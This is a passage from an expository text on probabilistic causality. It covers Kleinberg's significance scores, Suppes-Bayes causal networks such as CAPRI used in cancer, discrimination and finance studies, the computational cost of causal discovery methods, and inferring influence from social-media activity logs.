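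- storms after low pressure: b + p + 0.9m = 0.8
- storms after the mercury falls: b + 0.794p + m = 0.646
- storms overall: b + 0.3p + 0.34m = 0.275

The solution is b = 0.05, p = 0.75 and m = 0, apart from rounding. The same approach gives the taxi a score of zero, and unrelated events no longer raise the scores of spurious causes. It works because the effects in these examples are additive. The effects of the two interacting coins are not, so both coins would still score zero. Huang and Kleinberg report lower error rates and faster computation than leading alternatives.

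Other work reduces how much users must know in advance. Kleinberg's *Causality, Probability, and Time* uses the score to infer how long a cause takes to act, which was given beforehand in the neuron test. Zheng, Claassen and Kleinberg's *Automated Identification of Causal Moderators in Time-Series Data* addresses effects that need a group of factors acting together. The comparisons described here all come from Kleinberg and co-authors, so they are not independent tests of the method.

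### From general scores to particular events

Kleinberg also uses the scores to explain individual events, such as one patient's illness. The approach builds on the philosopher Elliott Sober's principle that a strong general connection between two kinds of event supports the claim that one caused the other on a particular occasion, if both occurred. Kleinberg allows for incomplete records by defining the support for c as the cause of e as

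average significance of c for e × P(c occurred | the known facts)

where c must have occurred at a time when it could have caused e. Suppose asbestos has a score of 0.15 for lung cancer and smoking has a score of 0.10. If a patient certainly smoked but has only a 40% chance of having been exposed to asbestos, smoking has support of 0.10 and asbestos has 0.06. Smoking is then the better explanation, despite its lower score.

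This could be useful to a doctor with an incomplete medical history, but it cannot recognise an unusual case from its details. In a variant of Rosen's golf example, a squirrel kicks a ball straight into the hole. Squirrels' kicks usually spoil shots, so the kick has negative support, and the method attributes the successful shot to the golfer's swing. Kleinberg admits that the method can't take account of how this particular squirrel kicked the ball. Similarly, if a seat belt fatally injures a driver in a collision, the method attributes the death to the collision, because seat belts generally save lives.

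The formula is a reasonable way to rank which explanations to investigate first, but Kleinberg does not present it as a theory of what actual causation is. If Billy and Suzy both throw rocks at a bottle and their throws have equal scores, we can't use the formula to determine whose rock broke the bottle unless the data also record which rock hit.

### Did probability raising produce any new tools?

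The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the philosophical work on probability raising "did not give rise to any new computational tools" or new methods of detecting causes, and that causal modelling has largely supplanted it. This assessment appears in an edition revised in 2018, nine years after Kleinberg and Mishra's paper.

Taken literally, the verdict is wrong. Kleinberg and Mishra's program takes its first step from Suppes and models its score on Eells' average. In another example, McCracken and Weigel (2016) introduced two measures, penchants and leanings, in *Nonparametric causal inference for bivariate time series*. They say these measures follow directly from the assumptions of probabilistic causality.

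The score measures the difference that a cause makes while something else is held fixed, which is the central idea of the philosophical theories. A defender of the Encyclopedia could point out that the rest of the method owes less to philosophy, since Suppes' conditions eliminated only nine of the 650 pairs of neurons and the method for choosing a threshold came from statistics. The Encyclopedia's position on causal modelling is easier to defend, because the neuron test did not compare the score with a graph method that could use the same timing information equally well.

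## Suppes' conditions as a filter on Bayesian network search

Kleinberg's co-author Bud Mishra later worked with a group in Milan on a method that combines Suppes' conditions with a graph. A program tests every pair of events for temporal priority and probability raising, and rules out any arrow that fails either test. It then chooses among the remaining arrows by how well the whole network fits the data. This step replaces Suppes' test for spurious causes.

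Searching for a Bayesian network without such a filter is hard because the number of possible networks is enormous and because some networks with different arrows fit any data equally well, as the two graphs for the barometer do. Suppes' conditions reduce the number of candidates, and temporal priority determines which way an arrow points.

### Building the network

Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues (2015), in *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination*, called the result a Suppes-Bayes causal network. Every arrow in it runs from a prima facie cause to its effect, and no other set of such arrows has a better score. They used a standard score, the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

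log-likelihood − ½ × k × log m

Here m is the number of records and k is the number of probabilities needed to specify the network. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of the data under the network, so a better fit means a higher value. Adding an arrow never makes the best possible fit worse, so without the penalty the search would keep almost every arrow, including those that only fit noise.

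In the 100-day weather log, a drop in pressure and a fall in the mercury are both prima facie causes of a storm, so both arrows pass the filter. The table shows the part of the score that concerns storms.

| Arrows into "storm" | Log-likelihood | Probabilities needed | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −66.4 | 1 | 2.3 | −68.7 |
| From mercury | −57.8 | 2 | 4.6 | −62.4 |
| From pressure | −39.5 | 2 | 4.6 | −44.1 |
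| From both | −39.5 | 4 | 9.2 | −48.7 |

Once the network has an arrow from pressure, adding one from the mercury doubles the penalty without improving the fit, so the best network omits it. Comparing networks this way also gives the right answer about the commuter's taxi, where average significance gave the wrong one, because a network can include rain and roadworks as joint causes of lateness.

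Programs rarely score every possible network. Bonchi and colleagues used hill climbing, which starts with no arrows, tries adding or removing one at a time, and keeps each change that improves the score.

If every event has a different time, the arrows that pass the filter all point forward in time and cannot form a cycle. But Bonchi and colleagues also allowed arrows between events with the same place in the time order. Probability raising is symmetric, so if one of these arrows passes the filter, its reverse does too, and the search has to choose between them without help from Suppes' conditions.

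*CAPRI* (Ramazzotti, Caravagna and colleagues, 2014) added resampling to allow for chance. The program builds 100 new data sets by drawing records at random from the original data, with replacement. It then uses a statistical test with a threshold of 0.05 to check whether each of Suppes' conditions holds across them. Drawing more data sets makes the test easier to pass without adding observations, so the threshold does not have its usual meaning. After choosing a network, researchers can repeat the whole process on resampled data and count how often each arrow reappears.

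### Mutation frequency in place of time

The method grew out of cancer research, where temporal priority is hard to check. As Ramazzotti (2016) explains in *A Model of Selective Advantage for the Efficient Inference of Cancer Clonal Evolution*, doctors usually cannot follow one patient's tumour as it develops. Most data come from a single biopsy per patient, which shows the tumour's mutations but not when it acquired them.

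*Inferring tree causal models of cancer progression with probability raising* (Olde Loohuis, Caravagna and colleagues, 2013) treats the more frequent mutation as the earlier one. This makes sense if tumours keep every mutation they acquire and can acquire mutation b only after mutation a. Every tumour with b then also has a, while some have a but not yet b, so a is more frequent.

They also proved a proposition that links frequency to probability raising. If a and b raise each other's probability, then P(a) > P(b) exactly when

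P(b|a) / P(b|not-a) > P(a|b) / P(a|not-b)

So the more frequent event raises the other's probability by the larger factor. To see why, we can write both ratios in terms of P(a), P(b) and P(a and b), and cross-multiply. The left side minus the right side then equals

[P(a) − P(b)] × [P(a and b) − P(a) × P(b)]

The second bracket is positive whenever a and b raise each other's probability, so the sign depends only on which event is more frequent. The proposition is algebraic and provides no evidence about time. In the weather log, the pressure dropped on 40 days and the mercury fell on 40 days, so the two ratios are equal and don't show which came first.

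Frequency can also give the wrong order. Suppose mutation A occurs early in 10% of tumours and mutation D occurs early in 50%, independently of A. Mutation B develops later in 90% of the tumours that have A or D, and in no others, so it is present in just under 50% of all tumours. A doubles the probability of B, from 0.45 to 0.9, but B multiplies the probability of A by about nine, from 0.02 to 0.18. The method would place A after B, although A is a cause of B.

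The BIC score does not correct this mistake. With 100 tumours, an arrow from B to A would improve the log-likelihood by about 4.1 on average and add only 2.3 to the penalty. With a larger sample, the score would favour the reversed arrow more strongly.

Olde Loohuis and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is sound only if each event has at most one cause, and that biology has many late events that are frequent and have several causes. Ramazzotti and colleagues let users propose a combination such as "A or D" as a single cause, but someone has to suspect the combination first. In this example, "A or D" is present in 55% of tumours, so the program would correctly place it before B.

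### Tests on simulated and real tumours

The 2013 method, called CAPRESE, gives each mutation at most one cause, so its networks are trees. It scores each possible cause partly by

[P(b|a) − P(b|not-a)] / [P(b|a) + P(b|not-a)]

This measure cannot distinguish direct from indirect causes in a chain where each mutation requires the one before. For example, if a, b and c form such a chain and are present in 80%, 40% and 20% of tumours, both a and b score 1 as causes of c. CAPRESE therefore combines it with a measure based on correlation, which is 0.43 for b and 0.11 for a, so it picks the closer cause. A mutation with no strong enough candidate cause starts a separate tree.

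Olde Loohuis and colleagues tested CAPRESE on data simulated from 100 random trees of 20 mutations, so they knew the true arrows. They compared it with oncotrees, an older method that also uses frequency to order mutations, and counted the changes needed to turn each inferred tree into the true one. With 50 tumours, CAPRESE's trees needed about 6 changes on average and those from oncotrees about 13. With 250 tumours, CAPRESE's trees needed almost none and those from oncotrees about 6. CAPRESE also did better when the researchers replaced up to 15% of the entries with random values.

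They then applied both methods to seven chromosome changes in 87 ovarian tumours. CAPRESE inferred that a gain on one arm of chromosome 8 leads to a loss on the other arm, and then to a loss on the X chromosome. Oncotrees gave a different sequence. Nobody knew the true order, and the researchers had no biological interpretation of the result.

CAPRI, the 2014 method, allows a mutation to have several causes. Ramazzotti and colleagues compared it with six other methods, including CAPRESE, the PC algorithm and a search using BIC without Suppes' conditions. They simulated 100 networks of each of four types, with ten mutations per network and between 50 and 1,000 tumours per data set. CAPRI's networks had the fewest false and missing arrows on average, though CAPRESE came close when the true network consisted of trees.

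These simulations suited the filter because a simulated mutation could occur only if all its causes had occurred, so every cause was more frequent than its effect and raised the effect's probability. The filter could therefore remove a true arrow only because of noise or sampling error. In a further test, any one of several causes was enough for a mutation to occur. CAPRI still did better than its rivals, but its lead was much smaller, and it did not recover the networks perfectly even with 1,000 tumours.

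CAPRI's main test on real data used 64 patients with atypical chronic myeloid leukaemia, and Ramazzotti and colleagues checked the results only against existing biological knowledge. CAPRI inferred that mutations in the gene SETBP1 favour later mutations in ASXL1. Earlier research had found SETBP1 mutations to be especially common in patients with ASXL1 mutations. This supports a link between the two genes, but we would see the same association if ASXL1 mutations favoured later SETBP1 mutations. Ramazzotti and colleagues considered the sample too small to determine whether TET2 or EZH2 mutated first.

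*Algorithmic Methods to Infer the Evolutionary Trajectories in Cancer Progression* (2015) describes a larger procedure built around CAPRI. According to Ramazzotti's thesis, it reproduced much of what was known about colorectal cancer. This result is more reassuring than the ovarian one, although known biology also helped determine which genes and combinations the program considered.

### Accuracy with and without the filter

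Ramazzotti, Nobile and colleagues (2017) tested the filter most directly, in *Efficient computational strategies to learn the structure of probabilistic graphical models*. They ran the same searches on the same simulated data, with and without Suppes' conditions. The networks had 10 or 15 events, and the data sets had 50 to 200 records and up to 20% noise. The paper reports 4.32 million data sets, although the design it describes would produce 432,000.

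The filter improved accuracy by up to 10% and helped with every search method and scoring rule tested. The choice of search method mattered much less, although genetic algorithms, which combine and randomly alter promising networks, found more of the true arrows than hill climbing.

"Accuracy" here includes arrows that the program correctly left out. A tree of 15 events has 14 of 210 possible arrows, so a program that reported no arrows would be 93% accurate. But the filter also improved the share of true arrows found.

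It is harder to tell which of Suppes' conditions produced the improvement. A time order alone eliminates half of all possible arrows, because each pair of events can then have an arrow in only one direction. The unfiltered searches had no time order, so the direction of many arrows was a guess. A search using only the time order would have shown how much the probability-raising condition adds. As in the earlier simulations, an event could occur only after the causes it required, so frequency indicated time order more reliably than it would in most event data.

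### Discrimination records

Bonchi and colleagues used the method to look for discrimination in records of past decisions. The records had no times, so the analyst supplied an order. In a data set of 48,842 people, the order was age, race, sex and native country first, then education and family status, then occupation, and finally income. Supplying an order this way is usually safer than inferring it from frequency, because a person's income does not determine their race.

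The program treats each value of an attribute, such as "female" or "low income", as a separate event. To measure discrimination against a group, it runs random walks along the arrows from that group's event, and is more likely to follow arrows with larger differences in probability. The discrimination score is the share of these walks that reach the bad outcome before the good one.

Black people had a score of 0.994, where 1 is the maximum. In the data, 88% of them had low incomes, compared with 75% of everyone else. The score is so extreme partly because the filter lets an event have a direct arrow to only one of the two outcomes, since anything that makes a low income more likely makes a high income less likely. A group with only a slightly higher rate of low income could therefore also score close to 1. There was no known answer to check the scores against, and the supposed decision was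 just whether someone earned more than $50,000.

The Berkeley admissions data offer a better check, because statisticians had already studied them. The program drew arrows from "female" to the four departments with the lowest admission rates and from those departments to rejection. It drew no direct arrow from "female" to rejection. This agrees with the usual explanation that women applied to more selective departments.

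But the missing arrow does not show that sex made no difference within departments. Department A, for instance, admitted women at a much higher rate than men. Allowing the chance of admission to depend on sex as well as department improves the log-likelihood by about 11, mostly from department A, but requires six more probabilities, for which the BIC penalty is about 25. Leaving sex out therefore gives a better score, even though the difference in department A is too large to attribute to chance.

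### Financial stress tests

A financial stress test estimates how a portfolio would perform in rare but severe conditions. Gao, Mishra and Ramazzotti (2017), in *Causal Data Science for Financial Stress Testing*, wanted to generate such conditions from a Suppes-Bayes causal network. They first checked whether the method could recover known arrows from simulated data in which the returns of ten portfolios depended on five market factors. The data recorded only whether each factor or portfolio went up or down each day.

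These are their results using BIC without resampling:

| Days of data | Reported arrows that were false: no filter | With filter | True arrows missed: no filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50.4% | 37.6% | 94.9% | 67.7% |
| 1,000 | 55.2% | 43.1% | 93.5% | 39.1% |
| 5,000 | 66.6% | 48.7% | 80.9% | 33.3% |

The filter helped considerably, especially in finding true arrows. However, the filtered program also included the information that factors could affect portfolios but not the reverse, which the ordinary search apparently lacked, so some of the improvement probably came from that.

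Even with the filter, nearly half the arrows were false at 5,000 days, more than at 250 days. If the false arrows were mostly due to chance, we would expect more data to reduce them. Gao and colleagues explain that portfolios with similar exposure to the factors move together, which creates spurious links. The data included the factors, but only as "up" or "down", so the program could not distinguish a slight rise from a large one. As in the imperfect gauge problem, one portfolio's movement therefore carries extra information about the factors and helps to predict another's.

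With 250 days of data, keeping only arrows that reappeared in at least half of the resampled data sets reduced the share of false arrows to 24.7%, but the program then missed 83.3% of the true ones. With 5,000 days, resampling made almost no difference. The method did better in another simulation, in which each stock depended on only a few factors. With 250 days of data and resampling, 18.1% of its arrows were false and it missed 39.2% of the true ones. Gao and colleagues had not yet tested the method on real data.

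### True causes that the filter removes

Before scoring begins, the filter removes every arrow whose cause lowers the overall probability of its effect. In the earlier examples, it would remove the arrows from the contraceptive pill to thrombosis and from smoking to lung cancer, which a Bayesian network could otherwise include. In the financial simulation, it would tend to remove the arrow from a factor to any portfolio that usually falls when that factor rises, which may explain some of the missed arrows.

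Recording the absence of an event as a separate event avoids much of this loss. "Not taking the pill" would qualify as a prima facie cause of thrombosis, and the search could include it alongside pregnancy. The fitted probabilities would show that the pill raises the risk both among pregnant women and among other women. This approach fails only when the pill's two effects cancel exactly.

The two interacting coins are harder to detect. Hill climbing would usually miss them even without the filter, because adding an arrow from just one coin does not improve the fit. A more thorough search could find the connection by adding both arrows together, but no search can do so once the filter has ruled out those arrows.

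*Modeling cumulative biological phenomena with Suppes-Bayes Causal Networks* (2016) describes an extended version in which a logical combination of events can be a cause. "One coin or the other lands heads, but not both" would pass the filter. Such combinations matter in cancer because mutations in different genes can have the same effect. Colorectal tumours with a mutation in APC, for example, seldom have one in CTNNB1, since either is enough to disrupt the same process. When Ramazzotti and colleagues gave CAPRI the right combination in a simulation with three mutations, it found the link more than 93% of the time. Users have to propose the likely combinations, because there are too many to try them all.

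Bonchi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, their method finds the correct network if the time order is right and each effect requires all of its causes. If the causes can instead act independently, Bonchi and colleagues claim only that the method finds the arrows that satisfy probability raising. The guarantee therefore does not cover causes that the filter wrongly removes.

### False arrows from unmeasured common causes

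Neither Suppes' conditions nor the scoring step can reliably remove an arrow produced by an unmeasured common cause. For example, when the pressure gauge is right on 90% of nights, the mercury still helps to predict storms.

| Days in the log | Average gain in log-likelihood from the false arrow | Added penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 54 | 6.9 |

The gain grows in proportion to the number of days, but the penalty grows only with its logarithm. The program might draw the false arrow from the mercury to the storm with 100 days of data, and almost certainly would with 1,000.

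*A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (2013) warns against blindly using methods for learning ordinary Bayesian networks to learn causal ones. A score that rewards good predictions suits an ordinary network, but reading the arrows as causes requires further assumptions. CAPRI assumes the data include every event that drives the cancer's progression, which Ramazzotti and colleagues call an onerous burden on the experimenters who select the events.

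This assumption can easily fail when patients have different tumour subtypes. If two mutations are common in one subtype and rare in another, they will be correlated across all patients even if neither affects the other. CAPRI would then tend to draw an arrow from the more frequent mutation to the less frequent one. Ramazzotti and colleagues recommend grouping patients by subtype before running the program, which helps only if the grouping captures the differences that produce these correlations.

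## What each approach costs to compute

Ramazzotti and colleagues recommend filtering network searches with Suppes' conditions, partly to save computing time. Whether Suppes' approach takes less computation depends on the task and the alternative. Someone with a log may want to discover which events influence which, estimate the size of a known influence, or explain one particular event. Suppes' conditions are a method of discovery, usually compared with a search for a whole causal graph.

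### Counting pairs and triples

N types of event form N(N − 1) ordered pairs of a possible cause and a possible effect, or 999,000 pairs for 1,000 types. According to Kleinberg's thesis, testing one pair takes time proportional to T, the number of time points in the record, so testing every pair takes time proportional to N²T. The thesis gives only these growth rates, not times in seconds.

Average significance takes longer because it compares each prima facie cause with all the others of the same effect. In the worst case, where every event is a prima facie cause of every other, the time grows as N³T. The neuron test came close to this, since 641 of the 650 pairs passed Suppes' conditions. Scoring them took about 15,000 further comparisons. The 2,846 malaria genes could have required 23 billion comparisons, even counting each gene as one type of event.

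With 30 other factors, a single cause and effect has more than a billion full background contexts. *The Temporal Logic of Causal Structures* gives the work of testing them all as one reason to avoid them, but a program can skip contexts that never occur. If it sorts 100,000 records by context, it will find at most 100,000 contexts to test, so the computing is manageable. The main difficulty is that most of those contexts may contain only one or two records.

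Pairwise testing takes little computation partly because it considers one possible cause at a time. To find the two interacting coins, a program has to test combinations of causes. With 1,000 types of event, there are about 499 million ways to choose two causes and an effect.

Another reason it takes little computation is that it stops at prima facie causes. Testing whether they are spurious takes about as many comparisons as computing average significance, even if the program checks only single earlier events. But the taxi example required a partition based on both rain and roadworks, and 30 earlier events offer more than a billion such combinations, so testing fully for spurious causes takes far more computation than finding prima facie ones.

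### Testing for independence

The PC algorithm tests each linked pair of variables for independence, first with nothing held fixed, then with one variable held fixed, then two, and so on. *Structure Learning of Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2011) gives an upper limit on the number of tests when no variable has more than d neighbours in the true graph:

N(N − 1) × [C(N − 1, 1) + C(N − 1, 2) + … + C(N − 1, d)]

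C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The table compares this limit with the worst case for average significance. The times are rough estimates for 1,000 event types and 100,000 records, assuming that each comparison reads every record and that a computer reads a billion records per second.

| Method | Comparisons, 26 types | Comparisons, 1,000 types | Time, 1,000 types |
|---|---|---|---|
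| Pairwise tests | 650 | 999,000 | 100 seconds |
| Average significance | 15,600 | 997 million | 28 hours |
| PC, at most 2 neighbours | 211,250 | 499 billion | 1.6 years |
| PC, at most 3 neighbours | 1.7 million | 166 trillion | 530 years |

The PC algorithm rarely needs this many tests, so these figures don't rule it out for large logs. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that each deleted link shortens the list of variables to hold fixed later, which greatly reduces the work when the graph has few links. If most pairs of events are independent, the first round deletes most of the links after one test per pair, which takes about as much computation as Suppes' first test. The PC algorithm needs much more computation when most events are correlated, but Suppes' first test may also remove few pairs in that case, as happened with the neurons.

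Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, give an algorithm for which the amount of computation depends on s rather than on the number of neighbours. Here s is the size of the largest group of variables in which every pair is linked by an arrow whose direction the independences don't determine. In one of their example graphs, s is only 2 even though one variable is linked to almost all the others.

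They also prove that any method based on independence tests needs at least 2ˢ − s − 1 tests to confirm a graph, which is more than a million for a group of 20 variables. The proof counts tests directly, so it does not depend on any unproved assumption about how fast computers can solve problems, but it does assume that the order of the variables is unknown.

### Why finding the best network is hard

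Other programs score each network and look for the highest score. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ directed acyclic graphs, and a computer that scored a billion of them per second would take more than 130 years. Exact methods avoid scoring every graph separately, but *Embracing Discrete Search* (Wienöbst, Henckel and Weichwald, 2025) puts their practical limit at about 30 variables.

Researchers often explain this difficulty by saying the problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is an open question, known as P versus NP.

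David Chickering, David Heckerman and Chris Meek published a proof in 2004 that finding the smallest Bayesian network for a given distribution is NP-hard. As Claassen, Mooij and Heskes (2013) explain in *Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard*, the proof starts with the known NP-hard problem of removing as few arrows as possible from a diagram so that no cycles remain.

1. Replace each arrow in the puzzle with a small group of variables, one of which is hidden.
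2. Without the hidden variable, no Bayesian network can represent the group's independences exactly. The network has to use one of two imperfect versions, which need 16 and 18 probabilities for the two variables affected.
3. The version with 16 can complete a cycle, while the version with 18 breaks it.
4. The smallest network therefore uses the larger version as seldom as possible, and the places where it does so solve the puzzle.

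Claassen and colleagues point out that this argument fails for causal graphs that can represent hidden common causes. In such a graph, a two-headed arrow can join the two variables, which needs only 12 probabilities and never completes a cycle. Every group would use that version, so the finished graph would not help solve the puzzle. Wienöbst and colleagues add that the proof also does not cover the usual setting without hidden variables, because it relies on distributions that no directed acyclic graph of the observed variables can represent.

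Claassen and colleagues prove that a program can find the causal graph, even with hidden common causes, using a number of independence tests that grows as N to the power 2(k + 2), where N is the number of variables and k is the most neighbours any variable has. The proof assumes that every test gives the right answer. This growth is polynomial in N, but with 20 variables and three neighbours it comes to about ten trillion tests, compared with about three million for the PC algorithm, which assumes there are no hidden common causes. Suppes' test avoids the extra work only because it does not check for hidden common causes.

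Finding the smallest Bayesian network for an arbitrary distribution is NP-hard, but most people who want a causal graph have an easier problem, so NP-hardness is a weaker argument for Suppes' filter than it first appears.

### How much time order saves

Knowing the time order of the variables makes the problem easier still. With ten variables, each of the 45 pairs can then have an arrow in only one direction, which leaves 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) possible graphs. More importantly, these arrows cannot form a cycle, so the choice of one variable's direct causes does not restrict the choice for any other. Scores such as BIC are sums with a separate term for each variable, so a program can find the best direct causes of each variable separately.

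The first variable has only one candidate set of direct causes, the empty set. The second has two candidate sets, the third has four, and the tenth has 512. The total is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

A program can therefore find the best of 35 trillion graphs by scoring 1,023 sets. The number of sets doubles with each extra variable and passes a billion at 30, but limiting the number of direct causes slows this growth. With at most three direct causes each, ten variables have 385 candidate sets and 1,000 variables have about 42 billion. Ramazzotti and colleagues note that finding the best network takes only polynomial time once we know the order and set such a limit.

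Knowing the order helps methods that use independence tests even more. Franquesa Monés and colleagues observe that, given the order, one test is enough to decide whether an arrow runs from one variable to a later one. The test holds fixed every other variable that comes before the later one. For 1,000 ordered variables this takes 499,500 tests, the same as the number of pairs Suppes' first test would have to check. The graph method's tests are more demanding, though, since each may hold hundreds of variables fixed.

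Most of the reduction in computation credited to Suppes' conditions therefore comes from temporal priority, which any graph method can use. Probability raising can reduce the search further. If a variable has 30 predecessors and only 15 raise its probability, the number of candidate sets falls from about a billion to 32,768. But a graph search can also discard predecessors that are independent of the variable overall, as the PC algorithm does in its first round. The only additional reduction from probability raising comes from discarding predecessors that lower the variable's overall probability, and some of these, such as the contraceptive pill, may be real causes.

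### Measured running times

Graph searches on small problems now take seconds. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) reports these average times for graphs with few arrows:

| Method | 10 variables | 20 variables |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 1.3 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| GES, a step-by-step search by score | 1.6 seconds | 7.8 seconds |
| DAGMA, which adjusts all the arrows together | 2.4 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
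| GraN-DAG, which uses neural networks | 119 seconds | 212 seconds |

A researcher with 20 kinds of event has little reason to choose Suppes' test for its speed.

Wienöbst and colleagues tested the program FLOP on much larger graphs, in which each variable had 16 neighbours on average. FLOP handled 500 variables within a 30-minute limit, while an earlier program, BOSS, reached that limit at 150 variables. FLOP assumes that the variables are quantities with linear effects on one another, so these times do not apply directly to event logs.

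FLOP tries different orders of the variables, and for each order it picks every variable's direct causes from the variables before it. With a time-stamped log, a similar program could skip the search for an order.

FLOP's results also show when extra computing stops helping. In tests with 50 variables and 1,000 samples, FLOP found a network that scored at least as well as the true one in 84% of runs. But it recovered the true network in only 60%, ignoring arrows whose direction the data could not determine. In roughly a quarter of the runs, a wrong network scored at least as well as the true one. A faster search cannot correct this problem, though more data might.

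Time series can take longer to analyze. *Learning Temporal Causal Structure via Smooth Differentiable Optimization* (2026) introduces a method that took tens of seconds on two larger datasets. PCMCI+, a successor to the time-series method of Runge and colleagues, regularly failed to finish within three hours.

Searching for hidden variables also takes a lot of computing time. In *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026), one method took 8.8 minutes with 10 measured variables and 44.9 minutes with 11. A variant took between 14 and 15 minutes for both, so the steep increase is not inevitable. These times are still far longer than for ordinary searches of the same size.

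### Estimating an effect when the graph is known

Someone who already has a causal graph can skip the search for one. Adjusting the effect of smoking for where people live, for example, then takes one pass through the records and one weighted average each for smokers and non-smokers. This is less work than calculating smoking's average significance in a log with many other prima facie causes.

*Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (Mossé, Ibeling and Icard, 2022) compares reasoning about interventions with reasoning about ordinary probabilities by how hard it is to tell whether any model makes a given list of statements true. This also covers checking an argument, such as the front-door calculation, because a conclusion follows from some assumptions if no model makes the assumptions true and the conclusion false.

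Mossé and colleagues prove that adding statements about interventions and counterfactuals does not make the problem harder, because a program can translate each causal problem into a purely probabilistic one. Both kinds of problem are as hard as the hardest problems in NP if the statements only compare or add probabilities. If they can also multiply probabilities, both are as hard as deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

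The answer changes if the statements can include a summation sign. Adding up a probability over every combination of 30 yes-or-no variables takes more than a billion terms written out, but only one short expression with the sign. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) shows that when statements can use the summation sign but not multiplication, the difficulty rises from probabilities to interventions and again to counterfactuals. This assumes that some complexity classes are different, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. With both multiplication and the summation sign, all three are equally hard again.

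Both papers are about working out what follows from given assumptions. Their results imply that causal language need not make this reasoning harder. Someone still has to find the graph or justify assuming it.

### Explaining a single event

Explaining one event can take a lot of computation, even with a complete causal model. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks men's credit and rejects all women without checking. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. It would also have rejected her if she had been a man, because it would have found her bad credit, or if she had been a woman with good credit, because it would not have checked. Yet her gender was clearly the cause.

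Structural accounts of actual causation get this right by holding some of the actual facts fixed. Alice never had a credit check, so she did not fail one. If she had been a man and still had not failed a credit check, she would have got the loan. To find which facts to hold fixed, an exact method may have to try every possible set, and with 30 other variables there are more than a billion sets.

Urbaniak and colleagues instead sample these sets at random and average the results. Their scores matched the exact method's on all ten checks, and sampling still worked on problems too large for the exact method to finish in an hour. However, if only a few sets reveal the cause, sampling may miss them or take as long as trying every set. Sampling also requires a causal model that can simulate what would have happened.

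Kleinberg's formula for explaining particular events takes much less computation. Once the program has calculated the average significance scores, it needs only one multiplication for each possible cause. But the formula fails in Alice's case. Suppose half of all applicants are women, half have bad credit regardless of gender, and the bank lends to every man with good credit and rejects everyone else. Being a woman and having bad credit are both prima facie causes of rejection, but neither makes a difference among applicants who have the other, because the bank rejects all of them anyway. If the log contains no other causes, both therefore score zero, and the formula supports neither as the explanation.

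### The cost in data

Holding more factors fixed can use up the available data long before computing time becomes a problem. Suppose each type of event occurs in 1% of 100,000 records, independently of the others. A pairwise test has 1,000 records in which the possible cause occurs. Average significance needs records in which both that cause and another occur, and there are only about 10 of those. If we also require a third event, only about one log of this size in ten would contain such a record.

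The method that needs only one test per pair of ordered variables also has this weakness. With 1,000 variables, the last test holds the other 998 fixed, and no log could contain every combination of them. *Improving the Efficiency of the PC Algorithm* (Cai, McGregor and Jensen, 2022) notes that conventional independence tests quickly lose their power to detect a connection as the number of fixed variables grows.

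Some newer tests avoid this by fitting a statistical model instead of counting cases in each context. Cai and colleagues used such tests to hold large sets of variables fixed at the start of a PC search. The combined procedure needed between 0.5% and 36% as many tests as PC alone. The model-based tests do assume, however, that the model can estimate probabilities for combinations that seldom or never occur in the data.

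When there are many types of event, even a particular pair may rarely appear in the data. Math (2026), in *seq2cause*, studied vehicle fault codes of 29,100 types. If all types were equally common and each vehicle produced 300 codes, a given code would come before another given code in only about one in 19,000 vehicles. According to Math, methods that estimate a separate influence for every pair become impractical above about 1,000 types, and here they would need about 847 million estimates.

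Math instead trains a neural network to predict the next code from all the earlier ones, then measures how much each code changes the prediction, given the codes before it. This resembles holding the whole past fixed, but it relies on the network to generalise from similar histories. Training takes most of the computing time, and the same network can then analyse new sequences. The method still assumes that the log includes every common cause, and errors in the network's predictions can cause errors in the graph.

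Testing many pairs at once also requires more data. If each of 999,000 unconnected pairs had a 1% chance of passing the test, about 9,990 would pass as false links. To keep the chance of any false link below 1%, the program could require a result that would occur by chance only once in 100 million tests. A cause with a 50% chance of passing the original test would then need almost six times as many records to have the same chance of passing. That increase is small compared with the hundredfold loss of records from holding one more rare event fixed.

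## Inferring who influences whom from online activity records

Social media platforms record who posted what and when for millions of people, but outside researchers can rarely experiment on those people. According to *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025), a survey of research methods, studies of these records can follow huge numbers of interactions but do not support causal conclusions. Field experiments do support them, but they require the platform's cooperation. Suppes' conditions look attractive because a program can apply them to the records alone.

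Suppose a log lists 10,000 messages, of which 1,000 went viral. One user posted 50 of these messages early in their spread, and 15 of those went viral. The user's early post comes before the message's success and raises the probability of that success from 0.1 to 0.3, so it is a prima facie cause. Now suppose this user posts only about football.

| Messages | Number | Went viral | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
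| Football, user posts early | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Football, user does not | 950 | 285 | 30% |
| Other topics | 9,000 | 700 | 8% |

Football messages go viral 30% of the time with or without this user. Whoever writes a message chooses its topic before anyone else can repost it, so Suppes' test can use the topic to show that the user is a spurious cause, provided that the log records topics. (Sense two also requires the user to post about something else at least occasionally.)

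### Scoring accounts that spread harmful content

*Detecting Pathogenic Social Media Accounts without Content or Network Structure* (Shaabani, Guo and Shakarian, 2018) uses Suppes' theory to look for accounts that can make harmful messages go viral, such as those of terrorist supporters and writers of fake news. The program needs only a log of who posted each message and when, so it works in any language and without a list of who follows whom. But because it does not use the content of messages, it cannot control for their topic.

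The program relies on three definitions:

- A message is viral if the number of people who post it reaches a chosen threshold.
- A key user of a message is anyone in roughly the first half of the people who post it.
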